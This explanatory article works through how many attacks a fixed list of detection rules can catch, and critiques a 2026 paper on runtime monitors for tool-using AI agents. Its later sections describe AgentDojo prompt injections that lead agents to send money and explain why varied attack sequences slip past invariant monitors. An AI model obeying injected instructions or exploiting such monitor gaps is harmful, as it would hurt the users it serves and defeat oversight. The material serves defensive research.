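# How many attacks a fixed set of detection rules can catch

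## Rules, patterns and recall

A detection rule is a fixed test that a program applies to events on a computer or network, such as an incoming email, a packet of data, a file or an action by another program. If the test matches, the program flags the event and may also block it. Antivirus scanners, spam filters and intrusion-detection systems all use lists of such rules. More recently, developers have applied similar lists to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools one after another.

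If each detection rule matches exactly one kind of attack, a list of n rules can catch at most the combined share of the n most common kinds, however carefully the rules are written. A short list can therefore catch most attacks when attackers repeat a few kinds, but very few when the attacks vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, stated this limit for AI agents and proposed it as the reason one fixed set of eight rules caught 75% of the attacks run on one language model but 6% of those run on another. The same arithmetic holds outside AI. Whether the limit applies to a real system depends on whether each of its rules does match exactly one kind of attack, and on what the analyst counted as a kind.

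### Four rules

Suricata is a program that inspects network traffic, and its rules are called signatures. The example rule in Suricata's *Rules Format* has three parts. The first is an action, `alert`, which tells the program to raise an alarm on a match (`drop` would also discard the packet). The second is a header, `http $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any`, which limits the rule to web traffic from a machine on the home network to one outside it, on any port. The third is a set of options in brackets, which require the request to use the method GET and the requested address to contain the string "rule". A GET request for rules.html therefore triggers the alert, but one for ruel.html does not.

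Spam filters use looser tests. The simplest rule in Kettler's *Writing and Testing New Rules*, a guide for users of the spam filter SpamAssassin, adds 0.1 to a message's spam score if the body contains the letters "test". The rule also matches "testing" and "attest", so Kettler adds markers that require a word break on either side. He says single words generally make poor rules because they ignore context, and that even a phrase typical of pornographic spam may turn up in a health newsletter or a note from a doctor. SpamAssassin compares the total score with a threshold, 5 by default, so a rule worth 0.1 flags nothing by itself. A SpamAssassin rule is a rule in the strict sense only if its own score is high enough to flag a message.

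The third example is a single address. In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began to keep a list of network addresses that had sent them spam, and other people soon wanted to use it. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) documents the form that such lists later took. To add the address 192.0.2.99 to a list at bad.example.com, the operator reverses the four numbers, appends the name of the list, and creates an entry for `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com` in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. A mail server that receives a connection from 192.0.2.99 looks up the same name, finds the entry and refuses the connection. If the server finds no entry on any list it consults, it accepts the mail. The list is called a blocklist because it names the senders to refuse, whereas an allowlist names the only senders to accept. An entry usually stands for one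 address, but the operator can also write a wildcard, `*.2.0.192.bad.example.com`, to cover all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2.

The last rule belongs to a runtime monitor, a program that watches the actions of running software and flags or stops those that break a rule. Zhang's monitors watch an AI agent's tool calls. Their rules, known as invariants, have the form "after this trigger, that step must not follow within k steps", and Zhang set k to 5. For an agent that handles a bank account, one such invariant might be: after reading account data, do not send money within five steps. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, it looks like this:

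$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{read account data} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{F}_{[1,5]}\,\text{send money})$$

Here **G** means "at every point in the run", **F** with its subscript means "at some point in the next one to five steps", and ¬ means "not". (Zhang prints the general form without the ¬, which would literally require the transfer instead of banning it, but the accompanying text describes the later step as forbidden, so the ¬ is clearly intended.) An agent that reads the balance at step 2 breaks the invariant if it sends money at step 6, but not if it sends it at step 8, because that is six steps later. A customer who asks the agent to check the balance and then pay the rent will set off the monitor even though there is no attacker.

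### Terms and symbols

A **pattern** is the class into which an analyst sorts an attack, such as a malware family (a group of malicious programs that descend from common code), a sender's address, or a sequence of tool calls. Each attack goes into exactly one pattern. Security writing often uses the word differently. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, defines a *signature* as a "recognizable, distinguishing pattern", which merges the test with the class of attacks it is meant to catch. The ceiling makes sense only if the two are separate, because it compares the number of tests with the sizes of the classes.

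The **attack distribution** $\mathcal{D}$ is the list of shares: what fraction of all attacks falls in each pattern. Number the patterns from the most common downwards and write $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \dots$ for their shares, which add up to 1. The **top-n share** is the sum of the first n of them:

$$C_n(\mathcal{D}) = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

**Recall** is the share of attacks that at least one rule flags. An attack that sets off two rules still counts once. Zhang writes the recall of a rule set $\mathcal{M}$ as a sum over patterns,

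$$R(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_i p_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M} \text{ covers pattern } i]$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if some rule in the set catches that pattern and 0 if none does. This makes coverage all or nothing. A signature that catches half the members of a malware family has no place in the formula, though such signatures are ordinary enough. Counting attacks directly avoids the difficulty:

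$$R = \frac{\text{attacks that at least one rule flags}}{\text{all attacks}}$$

The two versions agree whenever every rule catches either the whole of a pattern or none of it.

The **false-positive rate** is the same fraction taken over harmless events:

$$F = \frac{\text{harmless events that at least one rule flags}}{\text{all harmless events}}$$

Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a rule that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1. Adding a rule can raise either number but never lower it, so operators must weigh missed attacks against false alarms. According to NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), many choose to miss fewer attacks even though this takes more of their analysts' time. Others limit the false-positive rate in advance. Zhang, for example, allowed no invariant that flagged more than 5% of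 harmless tasks.

### One hundred attacks

In this example, 100 attacks follow 29 patterns. Pattern A accounts for 40 attacks, B for 20, C for 10 and D for 5, and each of the other 25 attacks has its own pattern. The table shows the most attacks that a given number of rules can catch if each rule matches one pattern and catches every attack that follows it.

| Rules on the list | Attacks caught | Added by the last rule |
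|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 75 | 5 |
| 5 | 76 | 1 |
| 19 | 90 | 1 |
| 29 | 100 | 1 |

The middle column is the top-n share, in attacks out of 100. Three rules reach 70. Getting from 70 to 90 takes sixteen more.

These figures assume well-chosen rules. Three rules aimed at B, C and D catch 35 attacks, and three aimed at one-off attacks catch 3, both far below the maximum of 70. No three rules can catch more than 70 as long as each rule keeps to one pattern, and the proof of the bound makes this exact. The counts also describe attacks that have already happened, so a rule written for a one-off attack adds one catch to this table but may never match anything again.

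Suppose the same system also handles 10,000 harmless events, and the rules for A, B and C together flag 100 of them. Recall is 70% and the false-positive rate is 1%, but 100 of the operator's 170 alarms are false. The false-positive rate is a share of harmless events, not of alarms, and since harmless events usually far outnumber attacks, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. The problem is worst in the long tail of the table, because a rule for a one-off attack may flag as many harmless events as the rule for A while catching only one attack, compared with 40 for A.

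### The same attacks, sorted three ways

The 29 patterns depend on how the analyst chose to sort the attacks. Suppose the 100 attacks are malicious files and the analyst sorted them by malware family. Another analyst might sort them by hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. Attackers often alter each copy slightly, so say that four of the files are identical and the other 96 all differ. A third analyst might sort by the attacker's goal. In that case, 55 files steal passwords (all of family A and 15 of the one-offs), 30 encrypt the victim's data for ransom (B, D and 5 one-offs), and 15 send spam (C and the last 5 one-offs).

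| Sorted by | Patterns | Largest pattern | Top-3 share | Top-4 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | 97 | 4 | 6% | 7% |
| Family | 29 | 40 | 70% | 75% |
| Goal | 3 | 55 | 100% | 100% |

So the ceiling for three rules is 6%, 70% or 100%, and not one of the attacks has changed.

Merging patterns never lowers the top-n share, which is the share of attacks that fall under the n most common patterns. After a merger, the patterns that made up the old top n lie inside at most n merged patterns, which together hold at least as many attacks. If an analyst kept merging until a single pattern named "attack" held everything, the ceiling for one rule would be 100%.

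Rules can only catch patterns that someone can write a test for. A test for a hash takes one line and almost never flags a harmless file. A test for "steals passwords" is much harder to write, because a file carries no label that states its purpose. Signatures for malware families fall in between. One definition in NIST's glossary describes such a signature as a set of characteristics that identifies known malware "and some new variants". How many variants it identifies depends on what its writer chose to test. NIST's 2007 guide gives the example of a rule that looks for an email attachment named freepics.exe, which stops matching once the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe. The rule catches one of two patterns if the files are sorted by name, but part of a single pattern if they are sorted by the program inside.

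A top-n share is therefore a ceiling on what a given list of rules can catch only if the attacks are sorted so that each rule matches one pattern. In the example, the ceiling for a blocklist of hashes is 6%, and quoting 70% would greatly overstate what it can catch. For a set of family signatures, sorting by hash would wrongly give a ceiling of 6%, when three signatures catch 70% of the attacks.

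In real collections, the number of classes depends heavily on how files are sorted. Li, Roundy and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, studied billions of program files that appeared on 100 million computers over a year and found that 94% of them were present on only one machine. That figure covers harmless and malicious files together, and the harmless singletons outnumbered the malicious ones by 80 to 1. Flagging every file found on only one machine would therefore raise 80 false alarms for each real one. Sorting by family gives far fewer classes than treating each distinct file as its own class. The *BODMAS Malware Dataset* holds 57,293 malicious samples from August 2019 to September 2020, which analysts placed in 581 families, an average of about 99 samples each. Its maintainers later also published labels by category of malware. Jureček (2025) labelled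 malware at two levels as well, with 14 types and 17 families, taking the family from the file names and the type from a separate labelling tool.

Even malware families are harder to count consistently than they seem, because antivirus companies name them independently. The family that some products report as Andromeda appears in others as Gamarue or Wauchos, so an analyst who treated each name as a separate family would count one pattern as three.

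Analysts have even more freedom with AI agents, because no field has yet settled on a way to sort sequences of tool calls. Zhang grouped attacks by the tools they used, using Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of tools two attacks share to tools that appear in either. If one attack reads the balance, reads the contact list and sends money, and another only reads the balance and sends money, they share two of three tools, so their distance is 1/3. Zhang's threshold of 0.4 would group this pair together, while a threshold of 0.3 would keep them apart. Zhang reports that the division between models with bunched attacks and models with scattered ones held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5. This gives some support to the broad contrast, but less to the individual shares that make up the ceiling.

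Sorting the attacks by goal would have given yet another result. Zhang notes that Google's Gemini models produced varied sequences of calls even when the attacker's objective was the same, so attacks that fall into different patterns when sorted by tools would be grouped together when sorted by goal. Sorting by sets of tools also ignores the order of calls. An attack that reads the balance and then sends money belongs to the same pattern as one that sends money and then reads the balance, because both use the same tools. The invariant about account data flags only the first.

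## The bound and its proof

Zhang states the limit as an inequality, Theorem 1 of the paper. For any list $\mathcal{M}$ of n rules and any attack distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

$$R(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) \le C_n(\mathcal{D})$$

The list's recall is at most the top-n share, so in the example of 100 attacks, at least 30 get past any list of three rules.

Zhang adds a corollary that with n rules, at least a fraction $1 - C_n$ of attacks must succeed. That follows only if every attack the rules miss succeeds, and many attacks fail even without a monitor. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied recordings of 6,680 attacks on an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The recordings come from AgentDojo, the public test suite for AI agents that Zhang also used. With no defence in place, 1,931 of the attacks (28.9%) succeeded. The corollary's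 bound holds for missed attacks, but it holds for successful attacks only if the analyst leaves out of the distribution every attack that would have failed anyway.

The theorem has four premises:

- Each rule matches at most one pattern.
- Each attack shows exactly one pattern.
- The list is fixed, with n rules on it throughout.
- A match is all or nothing: a rule catches either every attack in a pattern or none of them.

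### The proof on the 100 attacks

Any three rules match at most three patterns between them, because each rule matches at most one. They may match fewer, since two rules may match the same pattern and a rule may match nothing. This step uses the premises that the list is fixed and that each rule matches at most one pattern.

Each attack shows exactly one pattern, so a rule for B cannot catch an attack that belongs to A, and no attack is counted twice. A rule catches either all the attacks that show a pattern or none of them, so the total caught is the sum of the attacks in each matched pattern. For example, rules for B, C and a one-off attack catch 20 + 10 + 1 = 31 attacks.

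The last step is to compare this total with that of the top three. The largest pattern on any such list is no larger than A, the next largest is no larger than B, and the smallest is no larger than C. Here 20 is less than 40, 10 is less than 20, and 1 is less than 10, so 31 is less than 70. This step is arithmetic and needs no premise about rules or attacks.

The general proof is the same with letters. If S is the set of patterns that the n rules match, then S has at most n members and

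$$R(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n = C_n(\mathcal{D})$$

Recall equals $C_n$ when the rules match n different patterns whose shares add up to $C_n$. For three rules, those patterns are A, B and C. For five rules there are 25 equally good lists, because the fifth rule can match any of the one-off attacks. Someone must also be able to write the rules and run them without too many false alarms. Zhang had to switch off two of eight invariants because they exceeded the 5% limit on false positives. The remaining six have a ceiling of $C_6$, which is lower than $C_8$ unless the seventh and eighth patterns are empty.

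The proof does not depend on temporal logic or AI agents, and the same sum appears in research on passwords. An attacker who can try only a few passwords on each account does best by trying the most common ones. The expected success rate is the sum of the shares of accounts that use each of those passwords. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* credits this measure to Boztaş. Passwords satisfy the proof's premises by construction, because each guess tests exactly one password and each account has exactly one.

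Zhang holds that the bound covers any fixed pattern-matching, including regular expressions (compact descriptions of sets of strings) and the signatures of Snort, a network intrusion-detection program. The proof applies to a list of these rules if each rule matches a single pattern. Detection rules aren't guaranteed to meet that condition, and people usually write regular expressions to match many strings at once, so someone has to check each list.

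### Loosening the premises

The bound holds even without the all-or-nothing premise. Suppose the rule for A catches only 25 of its 40 attacks. The rules for A, B and C then catch 55 in total, still under 70. A signature that catches only part of a malware family can lower recall but cannot raise it above the bound, as long as it catches nothing outside the family. Without the premise, though, there is no guarantee that any list of n rules reaches $C_n$.

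A changing list is a more serious problem for the bound. Suppose all 5 attacks of pattern D arrive after the last attack of pattern C. An operator who replaces the rule for C with one for D after the last C attack and before the first D attack catches 75 attacks, although the list never holds more than three rules. The theorem still applies to each period, using that period's attack distribution, but it no longer limits the total to 70.

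The bound also fails for a rule that matches more than one pattern. A single rule that matched both A and B would catch 60 attacks, which is more than the bound of 40 for one rule.

### The published proof

Zhang's proof derives the correct inequality from the stated premises, but one of its claims is unnecessary and another is false for real sequences of tool calls.

The claim that no two rules on the list detect the same pattern is unnecessary. If two of three rules both matched A and the third matched B, they would catch 60 attacks, fewer than 70, because the duplicate rule would catch nothing new. The proof requires only that no single rule detect two patterns. Zhang also asserts this, writing that each formula detects the specific pair of trigger and forbidden step for which it was built. However, Zhang defines the trigger as a set. If any member of the set can act as the trigger, a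 rule whose trigger is "read the balance or read the contact list" and whose forbidden step is "send money" matches two simple pairs of calls. Those pairs count as one pattern only if the analyst has grouped them together.

Patterns do not exclude one another just because they are distinct pairs. An agent might read the balance, read the contact list, send money and then send an email. These four calls contain six ordered pairs, all within Zhang's window of five steps. If one invariant forbids sending money after reading the balance, and another forbids sending an email after reading the contact list, this run breaks both.

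Recorded attacks do overlap in this way. Kekatos and colleagues applied five rules to the 1,931 successful attacks, each rule aimed at a class of risky action such as moving money or deleting something without prior approval. Together, the rules flagged 1,354 attacks, a recall of 70.1%, and 36 of 123 harmless runs. But the separate counts for the five rules add up to 1,677. Their breakdown implies that 1,031 attacks triggered exactly one rule and the other 323 triggered exactly two. Adding the recall of each rule would therefore give 86.8%. These rules are broader than Zhang's pairs, and some tool names fall into two classes, so a single call may sometimes have triggered two rules. Even so, the recalls of separate rules do not add up as the proof assumes.

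Recall can exceed the ceiling when attacks match more than one pattern. Suppose the analyst assigns each of the 100 attacks to one pattern, but 15 of the one-off attacks also contain the pair of calls that defines A. A rule for A then catches 55 attacks, although only 40 are assigned to A and $C_1$ is therefore 40%. Rules for A, B and C together catch 85 attacks, more than the ceiling of 70.

There is a simple repair. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of attacks that contain pattern i, whether or not they contain others too, and number the patterns so that $q_1$ is the largest. A's share is now 55%, and the shares may add up to more than 1. An attack that contains two of the matched patterns counts once towards recall but twice in the sum of shares, so the sum can only be too high:

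$$R(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in S} q_i \;\le\; q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n$$

The bound is looser as a result. Its right-hand side may exceed 100%, in which case it rules out nothing, and even the best list may catch fewer attacks than it allows. Zhang's measured shares differ because they come from placing each attack in a single cluster. A measured $C_8$ is therefore a strict ceiling only if the rules for one cluster never match attacks in another.

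### Three attack distributions

How much the theorem restricts a defender depends on how fast the shares fall from one pattern to the next.

Suppose first that each pattern is half as common as the one before: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every new rule then catches half of what the earlier ones missed, and

$$C_n = 1 - \frac{1}{2^n}$$

Eight rules can catch 255 of every 256 attacks, or 99.6%. The remaining patterns together account for so few attacks that it hardly matters if there are infinitely many of them.

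A slower decline gives a very different answer. Word counts in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If attacks follow the same law over a million patterns, each pattern's share is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Write $h_n$ for the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$. The shares have to add up to 1, so

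$$C_n = \frac{h_n}{h_{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx \frac{h_n}{14.39}$$

For eight rules, $h_8$ is about 2.72 and the ceiling is about 19%.

When all m patterns are equally common, $C_n = n/m$. Zhang gives this result as an approximation for lists much shorter than m, but with exactly equal shares it is exact for any list up to length m. Equal shares are also the worst case for the defender. The n most common patterns are, on average, at least as common as all m patterns, so no distribution over m patterns has a ceiling below n/m.

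| Rules on the list | Each share half the last | Share proportional to 1/rank, a million patterns | Equal shares, a million patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.9% | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 19% | 0.0008% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 36% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 68% | 1% |

In the 1/rank column, making the list ten times longer adds about 16 percentage points, whether it grows from 100 to 1,000 rules or from 1,000 to 10,000, because $h_n$ grows roughly like the logarithm of n. Catching half of all attacks takes about 750 rules, and catching 90% takes about 237,000.

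These figures also depend on the total number of patterns. With 1/rank shares over a thousand patterns, the ceiling for eight rules is 36%, and over a billion it is 13%. The sum $h_n$ grows without limit, so the law cannot hold over infinitely many patterns. An analyst who fits this curve to the common attacks still has to guess how many patterns there are in total.

The return on each extra rule can never rise if the operator adds rules in the best order. The nth rule adds exactly $p_n$, and the patterns run from most to least common. There is even a limit that holds for every distribution. The first n shares are all at least as large as $p_n$, and together they cannot exceed 1, so

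$$p_n \le \frac{1}{n}$$

The hundredth rule on a best possible list therefore adds at most one percentage point. Under the 1/rank law it adds 0.07 points, and the ten-thousandth rule adds about 7 attacks in every million. When all shares are equal, every rule adds the same amount, which is one attack in every million if there are a million patterns.

Password cracking shows the same flattening in practice. Bonneau compared studies going back to 1979, most of which broke between 20% and 50% of accounts with dictionaries of roughly a million to a billion entries. In all of them, returns diminished as the dictionary grew. Bonneau also describes the inverse measure, which is the smallest number of guesses that breaks a chosen share of accounts. For a defender, this is the number of rules needed to reach a target recall.

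### Why this is not undecidability

An older and better-known limit on detection concerns what any program can decide. Cohen (1987) showed in *Computer Viruses* that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. A virus, in this sense, is a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. Suppose a perfect detector D existed. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code, infects nothing if D returns "virus", and infects other programs if D returns "not a virus". D is wrong in both cases, so there is no perfect detector.

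In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes an arbitrary program P, redirects anything it writes to temporary copies of files so that P cannot infect anything, and adds an instruction at the end that infects a file. The combined program is a virus exactly when P stops, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

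The undecidability result shows only that every possible detector misjudges at least one file. As Evans points out, a detector may still be right nearly all the time, and one that flags every file misses no viruses. Undecidability therefore sets no percentage limit on recall. The counting bound does, but only for lists in which each rule matches one pattern. It does not cover a rule that flags everything, because such a rule matches every pattern.

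More rules help against the counting bound but not against undecidability. If there are m patterns, m rules can catch every attack. No number of rules gets around Cohen's argument, because a program that runs a finite list of tests is also a candidate for D. The counting bound applies even when each case is easy to decide. A mail server can check whether an address is on a blocklist with one lookup, but if a million addresses each send the same amount of spam, a blocklist of eight addresses catches only 0.0008% of it.

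One virus in Cohen's paper inserts random statements between its own instructions each time it copies itself. A simplified version might have 20 gaps and independently fill each one with a fixed statement with probability 1/2, or otherwise leave it empty. It would have $2^{20}$ equally likely variants, a little over a million, so 10,000 rules that each match one exact variant would catch just under 1% of the copies. A single rule that checked only the instructions common to all variants could catch every copy. Cohen gives a rule of that sort for a simpler virus whose first line is always 1234567. Before running any file, a program checks the first line and refuses to run the file if the line is that number. An attacker who knows about the check can defeat it by changing the line to 123456.

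## Entropy and the 2026 test on AI agents

To find the ceiling for n rules, an analyst needs only the shares of the n most common patterns. Zhang leans on another quantity, the Shannon entropy of the attack distribution, and treats it as the reason a short list of rules succeeds or fails. Entropy is a single number, in bits, for how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

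If every attack follows the same pattern, H is 0. If M patterns are equally common, H is $\log_2 M$, or 1 bit for two patterns and 3 bits for eight. The 100 attacks sorted by family have an entropy of 3.20 bits. The 25 one-off attacks are only a quarter of the total but contribute 1.66 bits, more than half of the entropy. Entropy gives rare patterns a lot of weight, which causes most of the problems described below.

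### The experiment

Zhang ran the experiment on AgentDojo. Each attack is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads while it works for a user, such as an email. The attacker writes the instruction, but the language model that runs the agent chooses the tool calls that carry it out. If the instruction is to send money, one model may send it straight away, while another looks up the user's profile and past payments first. The same set of attacks can therefore produce a different attack distribution on each model.

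The eight invariants came from 847 recordings of attacks on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in AgentDojo's banking and workspace tasks. (In the introduction, Zhang instead gives 847 as the total for all eight models.) Zhang then kept the list fixed, ran the same attacks on each of the eight models, recorded the tool calls, and counted how many attacks the monitor flagged. Zhang also grouped each model's attacks into patterns and calculated their entropy and $C_8$, the ceiling for eight rules.

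| Model | Entropy (bits) | $C_8$ | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

These models belong to an older generation, and by October 2026 all of their developers had released newer ones.

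Recall falls in each successive row of the table as entropy rises. The correlation between entropy and recall is −0.87, which squares to 0.76, so Zhang writes that entropy explains 76% of the variance in recall. The models' Elo scores, which rate general capability, showed no significant relation to recall.

Zhang then tried to repair the monitor for the worst case, gemini-2.5-flash, by deriving new invariants from attacks on that model. Recall did not change. Zhang concludes that Gemini's attacks are too varied for any fixed list of manageable size to cover, and that more data or tuning would not help. Zhang suggests this is because Gemini models use shorter chains of calls and issue more calls in parallel. For such models, Zhang recommends monitors based on probabilities or neural networks.

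This reading depends on the claims that high entropy forces the ceiling down and that the ceiling held recall down. The first is false in general, and the table does not support the second.

### Low entropy guarantees a high ceiling

Zhang's Theorem 2 relates entropy to the top-n share:

$$H(\mathcal{D}) \ge H_b(C_n(\mathcal{D}))$$

Here $H_b(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a two-way split into shares x and 1 − x. The inequality holds because merging patterns cannot increase entropy, and merging the top n patterns into one group and the rest into another gives an entropy of $H_b(C_n)$.

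From this Zhang infers that if H is below 1 bit, $C_n$ must be above 50%. The proof has a gap, because $H_b$ is symmetric. A share of 20% and a share of 80% both give 0.72 bits, so an $H_b$ below 1 excludes only a share of exactly 50%. The conclusion is still true, and a shorter argument proves it. Entropy is a weighted average of the terms $\log_2(1/p_i)$, and the smallest of these belongs to the most common pattern. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so $H \ge \log_2(1/p_1)$, which rearranges to

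$$C_n(\mathcal{D}) \ge p_1 \ge 2^{-H}$$

The quantity $\log_2(1/p_1)$ is called min-entropy. *Expectation Entropy as a Password Strength Metric* (2024) defines it as the information that every observation is guaranteed to give. The most common pattern must account for at least 85% of attacks at an entropy of 0.24 bits, at least 50% at 1 bit, and at least 14% at 2.81 bits.

This guarantee applies to the best possible list. Zhang also writes that below 1 bit "any FSA monitor achieves better-than-random coverage", where an FSA (finite-state automaton) is the simple machine that checks each invariant. That can't be right, since a list of rules aimed at the wrong patterns catches nothing however low the entropy is. The table also has counterexamples. The monitor caught only 31% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and 25% of those on claude-haiku-4-5, which has 0.89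 bits.

### High entropy does not guarantee a low one

Eight equally common patterns have an entropy of 3 bits, which is higher than the figure for either Gemini model in the table, yet eight rules can catch every attack. In the running example, where the patterns are not equally common, the entropy is 3.20 bits, also above both Gemini figures, and eight rules can catch 79 of the 100 attacks. Zhang nevertheless proposes measuring entropy on a sample of attacks before deployment and expecting recall below 20% if the entropy exceeds 2 bits.

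Formally, the claim is that if $H \ge \log_2(n+1)$, then $C_n \le n/(n+1)$ (Corollary 1). For eight rules, an entropy of at least 3.17 bits would mean a ceiling of at most 88.9%.

Here is a distribution that breaks it. Eight patterns share 90% of the attacks equally, at 11.25% each, and sixteen others share the remaining 10%, at 0.625% each. The entropy is

$$0.9 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.1125} + 0.1 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.00625} \approx 2.84 + 0.73 = 3.57 \text{ bits}$$

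This is well above 3.17, but $C_8$ is 90%, slightly more than 88.9%. Other distributions violate the corollary by much more. If eight patterns share 99% of attacks equally and the last 1% is spread evenly over a very large number of patterns, each doubling of that number adds 0.01 bits, so the entropy can grow without limit while the ceiling stays at 99%.

If H is above $\log_2 n$, there must be more than n patterns, because the entropy of n patterns is at most $\log_2 n$ bits. So $C_n$ is below 100% and some attacks get past n rules. To say how many, the analyst also needs to know m, the total number of patterns.

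The correct inequality comes from splitting the entropy into three parts. One part is the entropy of the split between the top n patterns and the rest, which is $H_b(C_n)$. Another is the entropy within the top n, which is at most $\log_2 n$ and counts in proportion to their share, $C_n$. The remaining part is the entropy within the other m − n patterns, which is at most $\log_2(m-n)$ and counts in proportion to $1 - C_n$. Together they give

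$$H(\mathcal{D}) \le H_b(C_n) + C_n \log_2 n + (1-C_n)\log_2(m-n)$$

for any m greater than n. In the counterexample, the three parts are 0.47, 2.70 and 0.40, which add up to exactly 3.57 because the patterns within each group are equally common.

The right-hand side is largest when $C_n$ is n/m, its lowest possible value, and falls to $\log_2 n$ as $C_n$ rises to 100%. Entropy therefore limits $C_n$ only if it exceeds $\log_2 n$, and how tight the limit is depends on m. With an entropy of 5.9 bits, eight rules can catch at most 43% of attacks if there are 88 patterns, and at most 91% if there are a billion. For eight rules, an entropy of 3 bits or less sets no limit, so the 2.64 and 2.81 bits in the table would be compatible with a ceiling of 100%.

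### The same question in password research

Password researchers, who use the top-n share to measure an attacker's success, argued about entropy long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Massey (1994) proved in *Guessing and Entropy* that when the entropy $H$ is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses needed to find a secret is at least $\tfrac{1}{4}2^{H} + 1$. High entropy therefore guarantees many guesses on average. But Massey also proved that entropy gives no useful upper bound on this average, which can be arbitrarily large even when the entropy is close to zero.

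Suppose 99% of users choose the same password and the other 1% choose at random from about a million ($2^{20}$). The entropy is only 0.28 bits, but finding a user's password takes about 5,200 guesses on average, and the 1% account for nearly all of that average. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (2012) says Massey's result raised serious doubts about entropy as a measure of guessing difficulty.

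The average number of guesses is also a poor guide because a few extreme cases can dominate it. Bonneau illustrates this with passwords leaked from the gaming site RockYou, where more than twenty users seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings. Those accounts alone raise the average for the whole site above $2^{106}$ guesses, although a real attacker would simply give up on them. Similarly, a defender with a short list of rules will miss attacks in the far tail anyway, so their exact variety doesn't affect recall.

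Two distributions can have the same entropy but very different ceilings. *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (2013) gives an example, worked out here for 20 bits. On one site, half the users choose a string of 19 ones and the other half choose at random among all strings of 38 binary digits. On another, everyone chooses at random among all strings of 20 binary digits. Both distributions have 20 bits of entropy, but breaking half the accounts takes one guess on the first site and 524,288 on the second. If these were attack patterns, the ceiling for a single rule would be 50% for the first distribution and 0.0001% for the second.

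Bonneau explains that entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password if each question can be about any set of passwords, such as "is it one of these five thousand?" A login page lets an attacker test only one password at a time, and a rule that matches a single pattern has the same limit. Three questions about sets can identify one of eight equally common patterns, but covering all eight takes eight single-pattern rules.

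Bonneau also cites proofs that, for any success rate below 100%, there are distributions whose entropy exceeds the true difficulty of guessing, also expressed in bits, by any chosen amount. That result, in print fourteen years before Corollary 1, rules out anything like it. *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices* (2011) likewise notes that entropy does not relate directly to how easily an attacker can guess a password.

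Entropy also takes more data to estimate. With 69 million passwords, Bonneau's estimate of the entropy was still rising as the sample grew, while the estimate of how many accounts ten guesses would break had settled early. An analyst who wants to know what eight rules can catch is better off estimating $C_8$ directly.

### The published figures contradict one another

The entropy and $C_8$ that Zhang reports for gemini-2.5-flash cannot both be right. If the top eight patterns hold 27% of attacks, the eighth holds at most 27/8, or about 3.4%, and no pattern outside the top eight holds more than that. Those other patterns hold the remaining 73% of attacks. Each contributes its share times at least $\log_2(1/0.034)$ bits, so together they contribute at least 3.57 bits, which is more than the reported total entropy of 2.81.

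Including the combined share of the top eight patterns, $C_8$, raises the minimum entropy to about 4.9 bits. The least spread-out distribution with a $C_8$ of 27% has 29 patterns of 3.375% each and one of 2.125%. The same kind of calculation rules out every other row of the table.

| Model | Reported $C_8$ | Lowest possible entropy | Reported entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 98% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
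| gpt-4o-mini | 97% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| gpt-4.1 | 95% | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 93% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 1.74 | 0.72 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 79% | 2.17 | 0.89 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 31% | 4.70 | 2.64 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 27% | 4.90 | 2.81 |

For the first six models, entropy is lowest when one pattern is very common and all the others are equally rare. With a $C_8$ of 97%, for example, the minimum occurs with roughly one pattern at 96.58% and 57 others at 0.06% each. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain the differences.

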